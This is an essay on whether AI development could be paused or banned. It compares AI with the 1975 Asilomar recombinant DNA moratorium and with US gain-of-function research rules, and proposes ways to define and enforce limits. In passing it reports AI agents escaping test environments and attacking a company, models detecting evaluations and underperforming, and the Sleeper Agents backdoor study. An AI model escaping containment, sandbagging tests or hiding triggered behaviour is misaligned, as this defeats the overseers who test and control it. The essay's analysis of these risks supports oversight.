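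Permanent rules took another 16 months. In July 1975 the committee overrode a draft by its own subcommittee, and 48 biologists petitioned NIH, complaining that the committee had substantially lowered the safety standards. The committee then reviewed three drafts and wrote a new version. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, after public hearings. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become dangerous. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978.

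### Who stopped and who objected

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that all scientists had observed the moratorium, and Grace accepts this. But the evidence comes largely from the organisers, and nobody inspected laboratories. A secret breach might have gone undetected, as the Soviet weapons programme did for years.

The claim is easier to believe for university laboratories, because biologists got credit for an experiment only by publishing it. Fredrickson observes that scientists usually announce their discoveries. A team that secretly broke the pause could not have claimed to be first without admitting the violation.

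Biologists did not always keep their promises about safety. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was studying hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. James Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, wanted samples and listed the ways he could force Lewis to provide them. Lewis thought recipients should first agree in writing to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions, and NIH adopted his idea. But Fredrickson reports that several recipients did not keep the agreement. The moratorium was different because the whole field knew about it, and anyone who broke it would have had to face colleagues who had given up their own experiments.

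Some scientists went further than the signatories had asked. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped plasmid experiments he had already begun, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Others objected to the pause or to the rules that replaced it. A few thought nobody should ever restrict scientific inquiry. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that hardly anyone at Asilomar had experience with dangerous microbes. He nevertheless voted for the final statement, because he had not had time to consider all the issues. Watson, Cohen, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky voted against the statement.

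There is no record that any of these critics broke the moratorium. Watson changed his mind about the danger within months of signing the letter, and later recalled being depressed because he did not know when his laboratory could start its experiments. The pause would have failed if scientists who doubted the hazard had gone ahead with the experiments.

Berg thought companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily because their laboratories and factories stood among people's homes. He expected that neighbours would have picketed a company caught ignoring the rules and forced it to close, and building a very secure laboratory was cheaper than risking closure.

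This record concerns the guidelines, which allowed companies to keep working, so it is much weaker evidence about whether companies would have obeyed a pause. Eli Lilly, a major insulin producer, sent someone to Asilomar because it hoped to make insulin in bacteria, but no company had a recombinant product to withdraw in 1974.

### Why the pause held

The field was small, and its own leaders called for the pause. Berg could gather a representative group at MIT for a single day, and most of the key people later fitted into a chapel in California. Three of the five scientists who signed the Asilomar report for the organising committee won Nobel Prizes, one of them later the same year. It is hard to say how much the field's size mattered, since the main testimony Grace cites for its importance is a remark by Martin Rees, an astronomer.

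The main funder, NIH, also supported the request. It paid for much of the world's molecular biology, and its director promised on the day of the announcement to act on the committee's recommendations. The French government's research agency went further and imposed a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer. NIH did not enforce the pause in the United States, but biologists who depended on its grants had good reason not to ignore it.

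Grace also lists fear of lawsuits and fear of legislation, but these explain the rules better than the pause. Roger Dworkin spoke on legal liability only on the last evening at Asilomar, after scientists had been waiting for seven months. Brenner repeatedly warned the participants that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government might step in. Those fears helped the scientists replace a temporary halt with rules they had written themselves and could accept.

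The politics of the time also made scientists more willing to stop. Many had protested against the Vietnam War or thought about physicists' responsibility for the atomic bomb. Mertz, who had recently been a student activist at MIT, recalled that she did not want to be responsible for even a one in 10³⁰ chance of danger. A risk that small would not justify stopping on any ordinary calculation of expected harm, so she was probably acting more on conscience than on an estimate of the risk.

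The pause also disrupted less work than most proposed AI pauses would. Biologists could continue nearly all their other research, and they knew that a meeting in early 1975 would reconsider the halt. Without a scheduled meeting, Watson and Cohen would have had much stronger reasons to defy the pause.

One successful pause cannot show which of these conditions were necessary. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, therefore looked for others. He found 20 leads, rated each for its similarity to AI development, and examined six. He thinks that self-governance is more likely under five conditions:

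- The risk is salient, usually because of recent events.
- The government looks likely to step in if the people doing the work do nothing.
- The field or industry is small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals and large customers, support the effort.
- So do some well-known scientists.

The two most successful cases were Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear fission research from reaching Germany. Szilard needed help from Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly held back a result about carbon, and then from the National Academy of Sciences and the journals, which organised a system for withholding sensitive papers. The threat of regulation seems to have played no part. An effort in nanotechnology, where the risks seemed remote, failed.

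Loke warns that he had few cases, many of them from biotechnology, and that he found it hard to separate the factors. In all six cases, people tried to govern themselves, so the sample cannot show what makes people try. The list of factors is more useful for comparing efforts that succeeded with efforts that failed, though six cases are few even for that.

### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If companies would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter,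 announced his own AI company.

Berg's group asked other scientists to join them in pausing certain recombinant DNA experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause, so most of its signatories were asking somebody else to stop. They also had no equivalent of NIH to back their request.

By 2026 some of the people who would have to pause their work were asking for restraint. In July senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In August, The New York Times' *OpenAI’s Two-Week Pause* (2026) described a halt at OpenAI as the first known case of a major laboratory voluntarily slowing down.

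The broadest call for a slowdown came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on pacing. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, whose company is now called SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with Amodei that day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories put aside years of feuding and endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

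The agreement soon ran into trouble. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that by 16 September the industry was split over whether to coordinate a slowdown. Two days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They hoped to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

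According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, and cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began before Amodei's essay. They do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. To win, they would have to show that the executives made an agreement, and four public statements on one day may not be enough.

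Even a weak case could discourage a joint pause, because company lawyers would have to consider the risk of another. The biologists didn't have this worry because they competed for discoveries but sold nothing, so nobody could claim to have paid for the experiments they postponed. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies, or at least made them possible.

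Fortune reported that in late September OpenAI announced a second halt to training after its agents again escaped a secure testing environment. The two halts show that a leading developer can stop briefly when its own systems misbehave. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop because of an incident at another company, or stay paused while a competitor moved ahead.

### How AI developers compare

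Leading AI developers now meet some of the conditions that helped the biologists and exceed them in one respect. The table covers Loke's five conditions and three others based on the history of the pause.

| Condition | Biologists in 1974 and 1975 | AI developers in late 2026 | How well AI developers meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient risk | A planned experiment, with no known accident | Agents have attacked a real company and escaped test environments | Well |
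| Respected scientists in support | Leaders of the field signed | Leading researchers and chief executives want a slower pace, though others disagree | Well |
| Small field | The leaders fitted into one conference | A few companies lead, with others close behind in several countries | Partly |
| Threat of outside rules | Scientists expected legislation if they did nothing | Lawmakers have proposed bans, but the president plays down the danger | Partly |
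| Gatekeepers | NIH, the Academy and the journals | No shared funder, and no need to publish | Poorly |
| Low cost of stopping | Other work continued, and nobody had a product to lose | Models earn revenue, and a delay may cost customers | Poorly |
| Breaches come to light | Scientists had to publish to get credit | Companies can train and use a model in private | Poorly |
| Legal safety in stopping together | No legal obstacle | Subscribers have sued over an alleged agreement | Poorly |

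Brenner could persuade biologists to accept their own rules because they dreaded the government's. Donald Trump responded to the September calls by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, and an AI company that believes him has less reason to fear strict federal rules. Amodei now asks for legislation, and a company that wants a law binding its competitors may prefer to wait for one instead of adopting its own rules.

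The size of the field depends on what people want to pause. Loke suggests counting only the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence, and by that count the field is still fairly small. The four companies that endorsed a slower pace might be enough for a short halt to the most advanced training, but not for a halt to all agents that write and run their own code, since anyone with a suitable model can build such an agent.

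The lack of a gatekeeper is harder to overcome. Loke thought journals and conferences were a promising way to shape norms in AI. That might work for university researchers, but a company can sell a model without publishing anything about how it works. Investors fund AI companies as NIH funded biology, but they generally expect growth. Companies that make advanced chips or rent out computing power have more control, since developers need them for large training runs. But they earn more when developers train more, so they would probably refuse service only if a government required it.

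### How the number of developers changes the odds

A pause fails if even one capable developer breaks it in a way that matters. If each of n developers has the same probability p of breaking it, and they decide independently, then

P(at least one breaks the pause) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of breaking the pause. With four developers, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That chance rises to about 40% with 10 developers and over 99% with 100, which is one reason to try for a pause that needs only a few companies.

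A longer pause, like a larger group, is more likely to fail. If each developer has a 5% risk of breaking the pause in any six months, the probability that at least one of four developers breaks a two-year pause is about 56%. The biologists had to hold out for only seven months, so their success is weak evidence that a halt that might last decades, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would hold.

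Developers watch one another, so they would not decide independently. One that sees a rival start a forbidden training run may do the same. In 1939, when Szilard first asked physicists to keep their results secret, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined and published, and physicists in the United States then published too. Imitation can also build support for restraint, as it did in September 2026, when three executives endorsed a slowdown within hours of the first.

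Some developers might break a pause out of greed, but a pause could also fail if every developer meant well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why by considering a group in which everyone wants the best result for the world and any one member can take some action alone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely it is that the most optimistic estimate is badly wrong.

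Suppose five companies are each considering whether to release an agent that would do great harm, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly concluding that it is safe. If any one company can release it on its own, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance falls below 1%.

Voting is one of several remedies. Members can also share their evidence before anyone acts, as the biologists did when they published the Gordon conference letter and then called a meeting. A member can also treat disagreement as a warning. If four capable companies have examined the same agent and declined to release it, the fifth should suspect that it has missed something. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that even a member who remains unconvinced defer somewhat to the group. Watson did this when he waited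 for Asilomar, although he had decided the danger was not serious.

Deference has a downside when the optimist is right, as later evidence suggests Watson was. Voting also helps much less if the members make the same mistakes. Five AI companies that all profit from releasing agents and use similar tests may make the same mistakes, in which case a vote among them would give the public little protection. An outside evaluator with different methods and no stake in the product could reduce the shared error.

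In October 2026 NPR asked whether AI leaders could follow the gene scientists' example. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, described slowing down as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse because it would remain even if every company judged the danger correctly.

If that description is accurate, each company would stop if it could be sure that the others had, so reliable monitoring might be enough to sustain a pause. Monitoring alone would fail if a company preferred to continue while the others stopped so that it could take the whole market. A pause would then need penalties large enough to outweigh the profit. The executives' statements suggest that they would stop if the others did, but they have an obvious reason to say so whatever they would do. Only a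 pause that required them to give something up would test whether they meant it.

### What would show that an AI pause could hold

The best evidence that an AI pause could hold would be a short joint pause with a precise scope. The leading companies could agree, for example, not to start any training run above a stated size for three months, and set a date to decide what happens next. Berg's group did much the same when it named two kinds of experiment to pause and called a meeting. An agreement to slow down would be too vague to test, because a company could always claim it would otherwise have gone faster.

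For an AI pause to hold, outsiders would have to be able to detect a breach. Evaluators inside each company could confirm that no forbidden run had started, and records from computing suppliers could provide a separate check. A promise nobody could verify would be closer to the agreement that recipients of Lewis's viruses failed to keep.

The companies would also need legal protection. This could come from a court dismissing the subscribers' suit, or from the government authorising a safety agreement or ordering the pause itself. Until then, each company could fear that joining a pause would lead to another lawsuit, and a company that wanted to keep going would have a respectable excuse not to join.

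A trial among the four companies that endorsed a slower pace would provide little evidence about developers elsewhere. Chinese laboratories and companies that publish their models' weights would also have to take part before anyone could be confident about a worldwide pause. Without them, the trial would still show whether the four companies could hold back while competitors caught up, which is the situation they say they fear most.

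The most convincing sign that an AI pause was holding would be a company that complied while publicly disagreeing. It might have a finished design, enough chips and impatient investors, and believe that its rivals were exaggerating the danger, but still wait until the agreed date. It would be doing what Watson did in 1974, with far more money at stake.

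## Whether a ban can be defined and enforced, judged by gain-of-function research

A pause can rely on goodwill because the people who agree to it know what work it covers and when they may resume. A ban also applies to people who never agreed to it, so officials have to define the prohibited work and find out whether anyone is doing it. The American government has been writing rules of this kind for gain-of-function research since 2012. The rules have stopped harmless projects and missed worrying ones. They have applied mainly to federally funded researchers and left much of the judgment to the agencies that fund the work.

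### From a voluntary halt to a funding pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. People rarely caught the natural virus, H5N1, but it killed an estimated 60% of those who did. For comparison, Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives an estimate of 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. Critics worried that the altered viruses might escape, and that publishing the studies would help someone make a weapon.

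Flu researchers then stopped this work voluntarily, as Berg's group had done in 1974. They announced a 60-day halt in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. Few people had to agree. The virologist Michael Imperiale thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying kind of research, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). In 2012 the government also introduced reviews for "dual-use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. It published further rules in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers resumed, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

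On 17 October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air.

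NIH's infectious disease institute decided which projects met that definition and sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 21 projects were paused. NIH later exempted 10 of them, The New York Times reported in 2017, so only about half stayed on hold for the full three years.

To apply the definition, officials had to predict the result of an experiment. People disagreed for years about one case, an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses that included work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics think the pause should have covered it. Defenders say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the altered version was not more transmissible in the sense the rule required. NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders, and the work continued.

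### Reviews that reached few projects

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a review system called P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). Funding agencies had to flag any proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A department panel then weighed the risks against the benefits. No other department set up a similar process.

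The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). The panel never reviewed the Wuhan experiments, because NIH had concluded that they did not meet the new criteria either.

Outsiders could not tell whether a short list of reviews meant that little dangerous research was going on or that agencies were failing to flag it. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, only the government's biosecurity advisers and a few members of Congress knew who sat on the panel. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times on complaints that the reviews were largely secret and ignored projects without government funding.

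The advisers also thought the definition was too narrow. They wanted it to include any engineered virus that could overwhelm the health system, even one that killed only a small share of the people it infected. COVID-19 had recently shown how many people a virus with a low fatality rate could kill.

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a replacement that merged P3CO with the dual-use rules and sorted research into two categories. The stricter category covered pathogens that might threaten public health or national security after enhancement. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review than before, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year. Institutions with any federal life-science funding would also have had to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work, according to Zimmer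 and Mueller (2024). But the funding agencies would still have decided which proposals needed the stricter review.

Nobody found out how well this policy would have worked. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a different one. Universities had already prepared procedures for complying with the original policy, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

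### The projects NIH suspended in 2025

The order introduced a broader definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research", required agencies to suspend funding for it, and set a deadline of 2 September for a permanent policy. On 18 June NIH gave the scientists and institutions it funded until 30 June to check their projects for anything that met the definition. The University of Maine passed the instruction on to its researchers.

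In July NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Very few involved the viruses that had started the dispute.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He believes NIH should have ended dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. This accusation comes from a committed opponent, and NIH says it strongly supported the order. But both sides have reason to object to the list of halted projects, which included work that worried almost nobody and omitted most of what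 the order's supporters wanted to stop.

Some harmless projects would have been on the list even if everyone had applied the definition carefully, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 10 projects in 1,000 are dangerous. A definition that identifies 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly includes only 5% of the rest would stop

0.9 × 10 = 9 dangerous projects and 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 harmless ones.

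If a ban halted 50 harmless projects and nine of 10 dangerous ones, more than four in five of the halted projects would be harmless. Officials could narrow the definition to spare the harmless projects, but they would probably miss more of the dangerous ones. A broad definition is easier to justify if it only sends projects to a quick review that can release the harmless ones.

During the 2025 suspension, the White House missed its September policy deadline by almost 11 months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the policy until it dismissed him that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused, so some tuberculosis researchers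 had waited more than a year for a decision on whether their work was dangerous.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The policy that the White House released on 28 July 2026 judges research by its possible consequences instead of by a list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A project loses federal funding if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The second is that it could seriously harm society, for example by filling hospitals or ruining a farm industry.

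A second category covers research that "could potentially" have such a result. An agency may fund this work after a new review body has examined it and the researchers have changed their plans to avoid the forbidden outcome. The U.S. Government defines an experiment as having this potential if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood".

Whether a project is banned or reviewable therefore depends on whether its risk is substantial or merely non-trivial, and the policy puts no number on either. Two careful panels could put the same 5% risk in different categories. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any help the research gives in developing new medicines against its possible harm. That is sensible, but it makes the ban depend partly on how reviewers judge benefits, which researchers will find hard to predict.

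Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists run experiments because they do not know the results, so they cannot always say beforehand whether one will make a pathogen more dangerous. If one unexpectedly does, the policy requires researchers to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report such a result, they may lose their funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

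NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the policy on the grounds that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. He also says everyone in biomedical research should watch for risks and be accountable for what they report. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe, rather than risk banning research that helps prevent and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

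Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Gronvall goes further and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Nobody can settle that from the wording alone, because much depends on the agencies' guidance and on how the review body reads the definitions. But Lipsitch's doubts are harder to dismiss as a defence of scientists' freedom, because he wants the policy to succeed.

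### Whether the knowledge justifies the risk

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses change all the time, and that scientists who know which changes help a virus spread can recognise them early. Their best example is H5N1, which has infected American dairy cattle. Between the start of 2024 and December 2025, the United States confirmed 41 human cases linked to dairy herds. Researchers are analysing the virus for mutations that would let it spread between people, and the disputed studies identified several kinds to look for. Supporters also hope such findings will help governments choose which vaccines to stockpile.

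Critics reply that a mutation made in a lab may never appear in nature, and that companies develop vaccines for diseases people actually catch. They also think scientists could learn enough from safer methods, such as computer models and weakened viruses. Supporters answer that only a gain-of-function experiment can prove that a natural virus could become able to cause a pandemic.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the evidence on gain-of-function research in *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven of the eight experts it interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of the seven called the advances incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. They were chosen for their range of views, so their answers cannot show what most experts think, but the split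 suggests that the medical benefits are much less certain than the scientific ones. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research, but one expert considered it proved "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

An experiment's benefit should be measured by what it adds to the safest alternative. Suppose a gain-of-function experiment would identify five dangerous mutations, and a computer model would identify four of them. Only the fifth could justify the extra risk, and only if knowing about it would change what health officials did, for instance by prompting them to cull a flock sooner. A general hope of learning something useful is a poor reason to risk a pandemic, but a project with a specific use and no safer substitute has a reasonable case for review.

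### Three ways to define a forbidden AI system

Lawmakers who wanted to ban some AI agents would also need a definition that other people could apply. They could define the forbidden systems by autonomy, by abilities shown in tests, or by the amount of computation used to train them.

| Basis of the ban | A fairly harmless system it would forbid | A dangerous system it would allow |
|---|---|---|
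| Autonomy: the agent writes and runs its own code, and no human can constrain each step | An agent that sorts a museum's photographs overnight on a sealed computer and writes small programs to do it | An agent with access to a bank's payment system, whose supervisor approves every step without reading it |
| Measured capability: the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software | A model that a hospital runs under close supervision to find and repair flaws in its own network | A model that has the ability but detects the test and performs badly |
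| Training computation: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A very large model that only forecasts the weather | A more efficiently trained model that has the same abilities as one above the limit |

A ban based on autonomy fits the concern about agents best, but a company could comply in name only by having an employee approve 500 steps in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each. The law would have to require that supervisors can understand each step and have time to stop it, and inspectors would have to watch them work to check. The museum's agent shows that the law should also consider what an agent can reach. Biologists likewise ask whether an altered organism could survive outside the laboratory.

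Capability is more closely related to harm, but a developer usually has to train a model before anyone can test it. A rule based on tests can therefore forbid keeping or using a dangerous model, but it cannot reliably stop someone from creating one. Gronvall's objection applies here too, because AI developers often do not know what a training run will produce. The tests may also mislead, especially if the model can tell it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to.

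Training computation is the only one of the three that a regulator can estimate before a system exists, so it is the most practical basis for refusing permission to build one. It is also the least closely related to danger. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have allowed DeepSeek-V3, despite its strong performance in 2025. Like the limits in Scher and colleagues' treaty, it would become less effective as algorithms improved and would not cover giving existing models new permissions.

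These definitions could work better in sequence. Training computation could determine which developers have to report their plans, tests could determine which models need stricter precautions, and a rule on autonomy could limit what those models may do without a person involved. As with pathogen research, a broad first stage will mostly pick out harmless cases, because people use huge numbers of AI agents and few are likely to be very dangerous. This stage will be tolerable only if reviewers clear the harmless agents quickly, which NIH failed to do for the tuberculosis projects.

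### Whom a funding rule can reach

A government can easily introduce a ban on funding because it can refuse to spend its own money without regulating anyone else, but such a ban doesn't cover privately funded research. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023, in a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service, that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens was in the private sector. Scientists who lose federal support might also move to private companies or to countries with fewer restrictions.

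The 2026 policy narrows this gap by regulating institutions as well as projects. A university that takes any federal life-science money must check all its research against the definitions and report each year any dangerous work that others fund. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal funds.

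The policy also exempts work done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list. A scientist may use AI to design a more dangerous virus under a federal grant, but may not use federal money to make it. The exemption leaves legitimate modelling unrestricted, including some of the safer alternatives that critics of gain-of-function research recommend, but it also allows someone to produce a dangerous design that others could copy and build elsewhere.

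An AI ban on the same model would not cover most of the developers it was meant to restrict, because private companies pay for nearly all the most advanced AI development. A rule that applied only to federal grants would restrict universities but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The government could copy the institution-wide condition and refuse contracts to any company that built forbidden agents, even for other customers. That would influence a company that valued its government work, but one with enough private customers could give up the contracts.

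The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whoever paid for the model. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and may consider criteria such as a model's abilities, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act therefore already combines all three kinds of definition, but it uses them to decide who has extra duties, not what to ban.

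Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main American penalty for breaking the gain-of-function policy is the loss of federal money, which has little effect on a laboratory that doesn't seek federal funding.

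European regulators have much more power over selling a model than over creating one. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue that the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face was exempt research, or that it was no longer exempt once the agents acted on another company's computers. Either way, a developer that trained a dangerous model and never released it would have a defence, which a rule about creation should not allow. A European ban on building some kind of agent would need a new provision that applied before release.

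### Who decides which cases reach a reviewer

P3CO's panel could review only what the funding agencies sent it. NIH chose which grants to support, judged whether they met the definition, and was likely to face criticism if a funded project turned out to be dangerous. An official in that position might overlook a risky project without meaning to hide it, because the agency had already decided the science was worth funding.

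Bhattacharya says agencies will no longer grade their own work, because the new review body will serve the whole government and publish its members' names. This is an improvement on a secret panel inside one department. The body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects are harmless. But the funding agencies set up the body, and it only makes a recommendation to the agency, which then decides. Scientists still make the first judgment about their own proposals. A researcher who wrongly calls a project harmless faces at most a one in four chance of an audit in a given year, unless the agency notices the error.

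A bill in Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would go further by creating a separate board whose vote would decide whether an agency could fund a high-risk project. This would stop funders from overruling their reviewers, but the board would still need a way to find projects that nobody had flagged.

AI companies have a stronger conflict of interest than NIH because they expect to earn money from the models they judge. They also choose most of the tests and decide when a result is serious enough to act on. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would see more than P3CO's panel did, since they could examine a model before the company decided it was dangerous. But like the new biological review body, they would have no power to refuse. A binding system for AI would need reviewers who could choose their own cases and whose refusals the developer could not overrule.

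The public would also need to be able to see whether the system worked. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to adopt standard terms for its reviews and to disclose more about who conducted them, but by December 2025 HHS had done neither. GAO then recommended that HHS publish key information about the risks its reviewers find and how researchers reduce them. AI reviewers could publish how many systems they examined, refused and allowed with changes without revealing how to build any of them. If HHS had published similar figures, the public would have known years earlier how few projects P3CO reached.

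### Building dangerous AI in order to study it

Some AI researchers deliberately create models with harmful traits, much as virologists have made viruses more dangerous. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. One method taught some of the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to detect. These findings are useful to developers because a model with a hidden fault might pass the same training and be sold.

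This work is better justified than much gain-of-function research in one respect. Critics of the bird flu studies could argue that the viruses might never arise in nature. AI developers regularly produce new models with methods similar to those under study, so they can apply a finding about safety training to the next model, and it may be useful within months.

But virologists can say that flu viruses will keep evolving whatever scientists do, whereas new AI models exist only because people build them. If a company studies deception so that it can safely build a more deceptive system, it could avoid part of the danger it is preparing for by not building that system. The virologists' argument applies only if other developers will build such systems anyway, and a company that hopes to sell its own has an incentive to assume they will.

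The risk also varies more than it does for viruses. A small model that inserts flaws into practice code on a sealed machine can do very little harm, even if someone steals it. It is comparable to a weakened virus, one of the safer substitutes that critics of gain-of-function research favour. The drawback is that findings from a weak model may not hold for a stronger one, just as results from a weakened virus may not hold for a wild one. Researchers will sometimes have good scientific reasons to repeat a study with a highly capable model, which could cause serious damage if it escaped.

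A rule for this research could require of AI developers what a careful reviewer should require of virologists. Developers would have to name the decision that the result could change, explain why they could not answer the question with a weaker model, and show that the test environment could contain the model if it behaved as badly as they intended. Most studies of small models would pass easily. A plan to test defences by giving a leading model new skills at attacking networks would need much stronger evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, reviewers should not assume that an experiment is safe because its purpose is to improve safety.

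## Whether norms reach a large and scattered community, judged by iGEM and DNA suppliers

The American rules on gain-of-function research mainly influence scientists who could lose grants, and the 1974 pause depended on biologists who mostly knew one another. Many people who build AI agents have no grants and don't know others in the field. A student can download a model and write an agent in a weekend without asking a funder or meeting a leading researcher. Biologists have had a similar problem since genetic engineering became cheap enough for high schools, and they have tried two ways of reaching newcomers. The iGEM competition teaches and polices students who want its prizes, and companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order.

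### How iGEM supervises its teams

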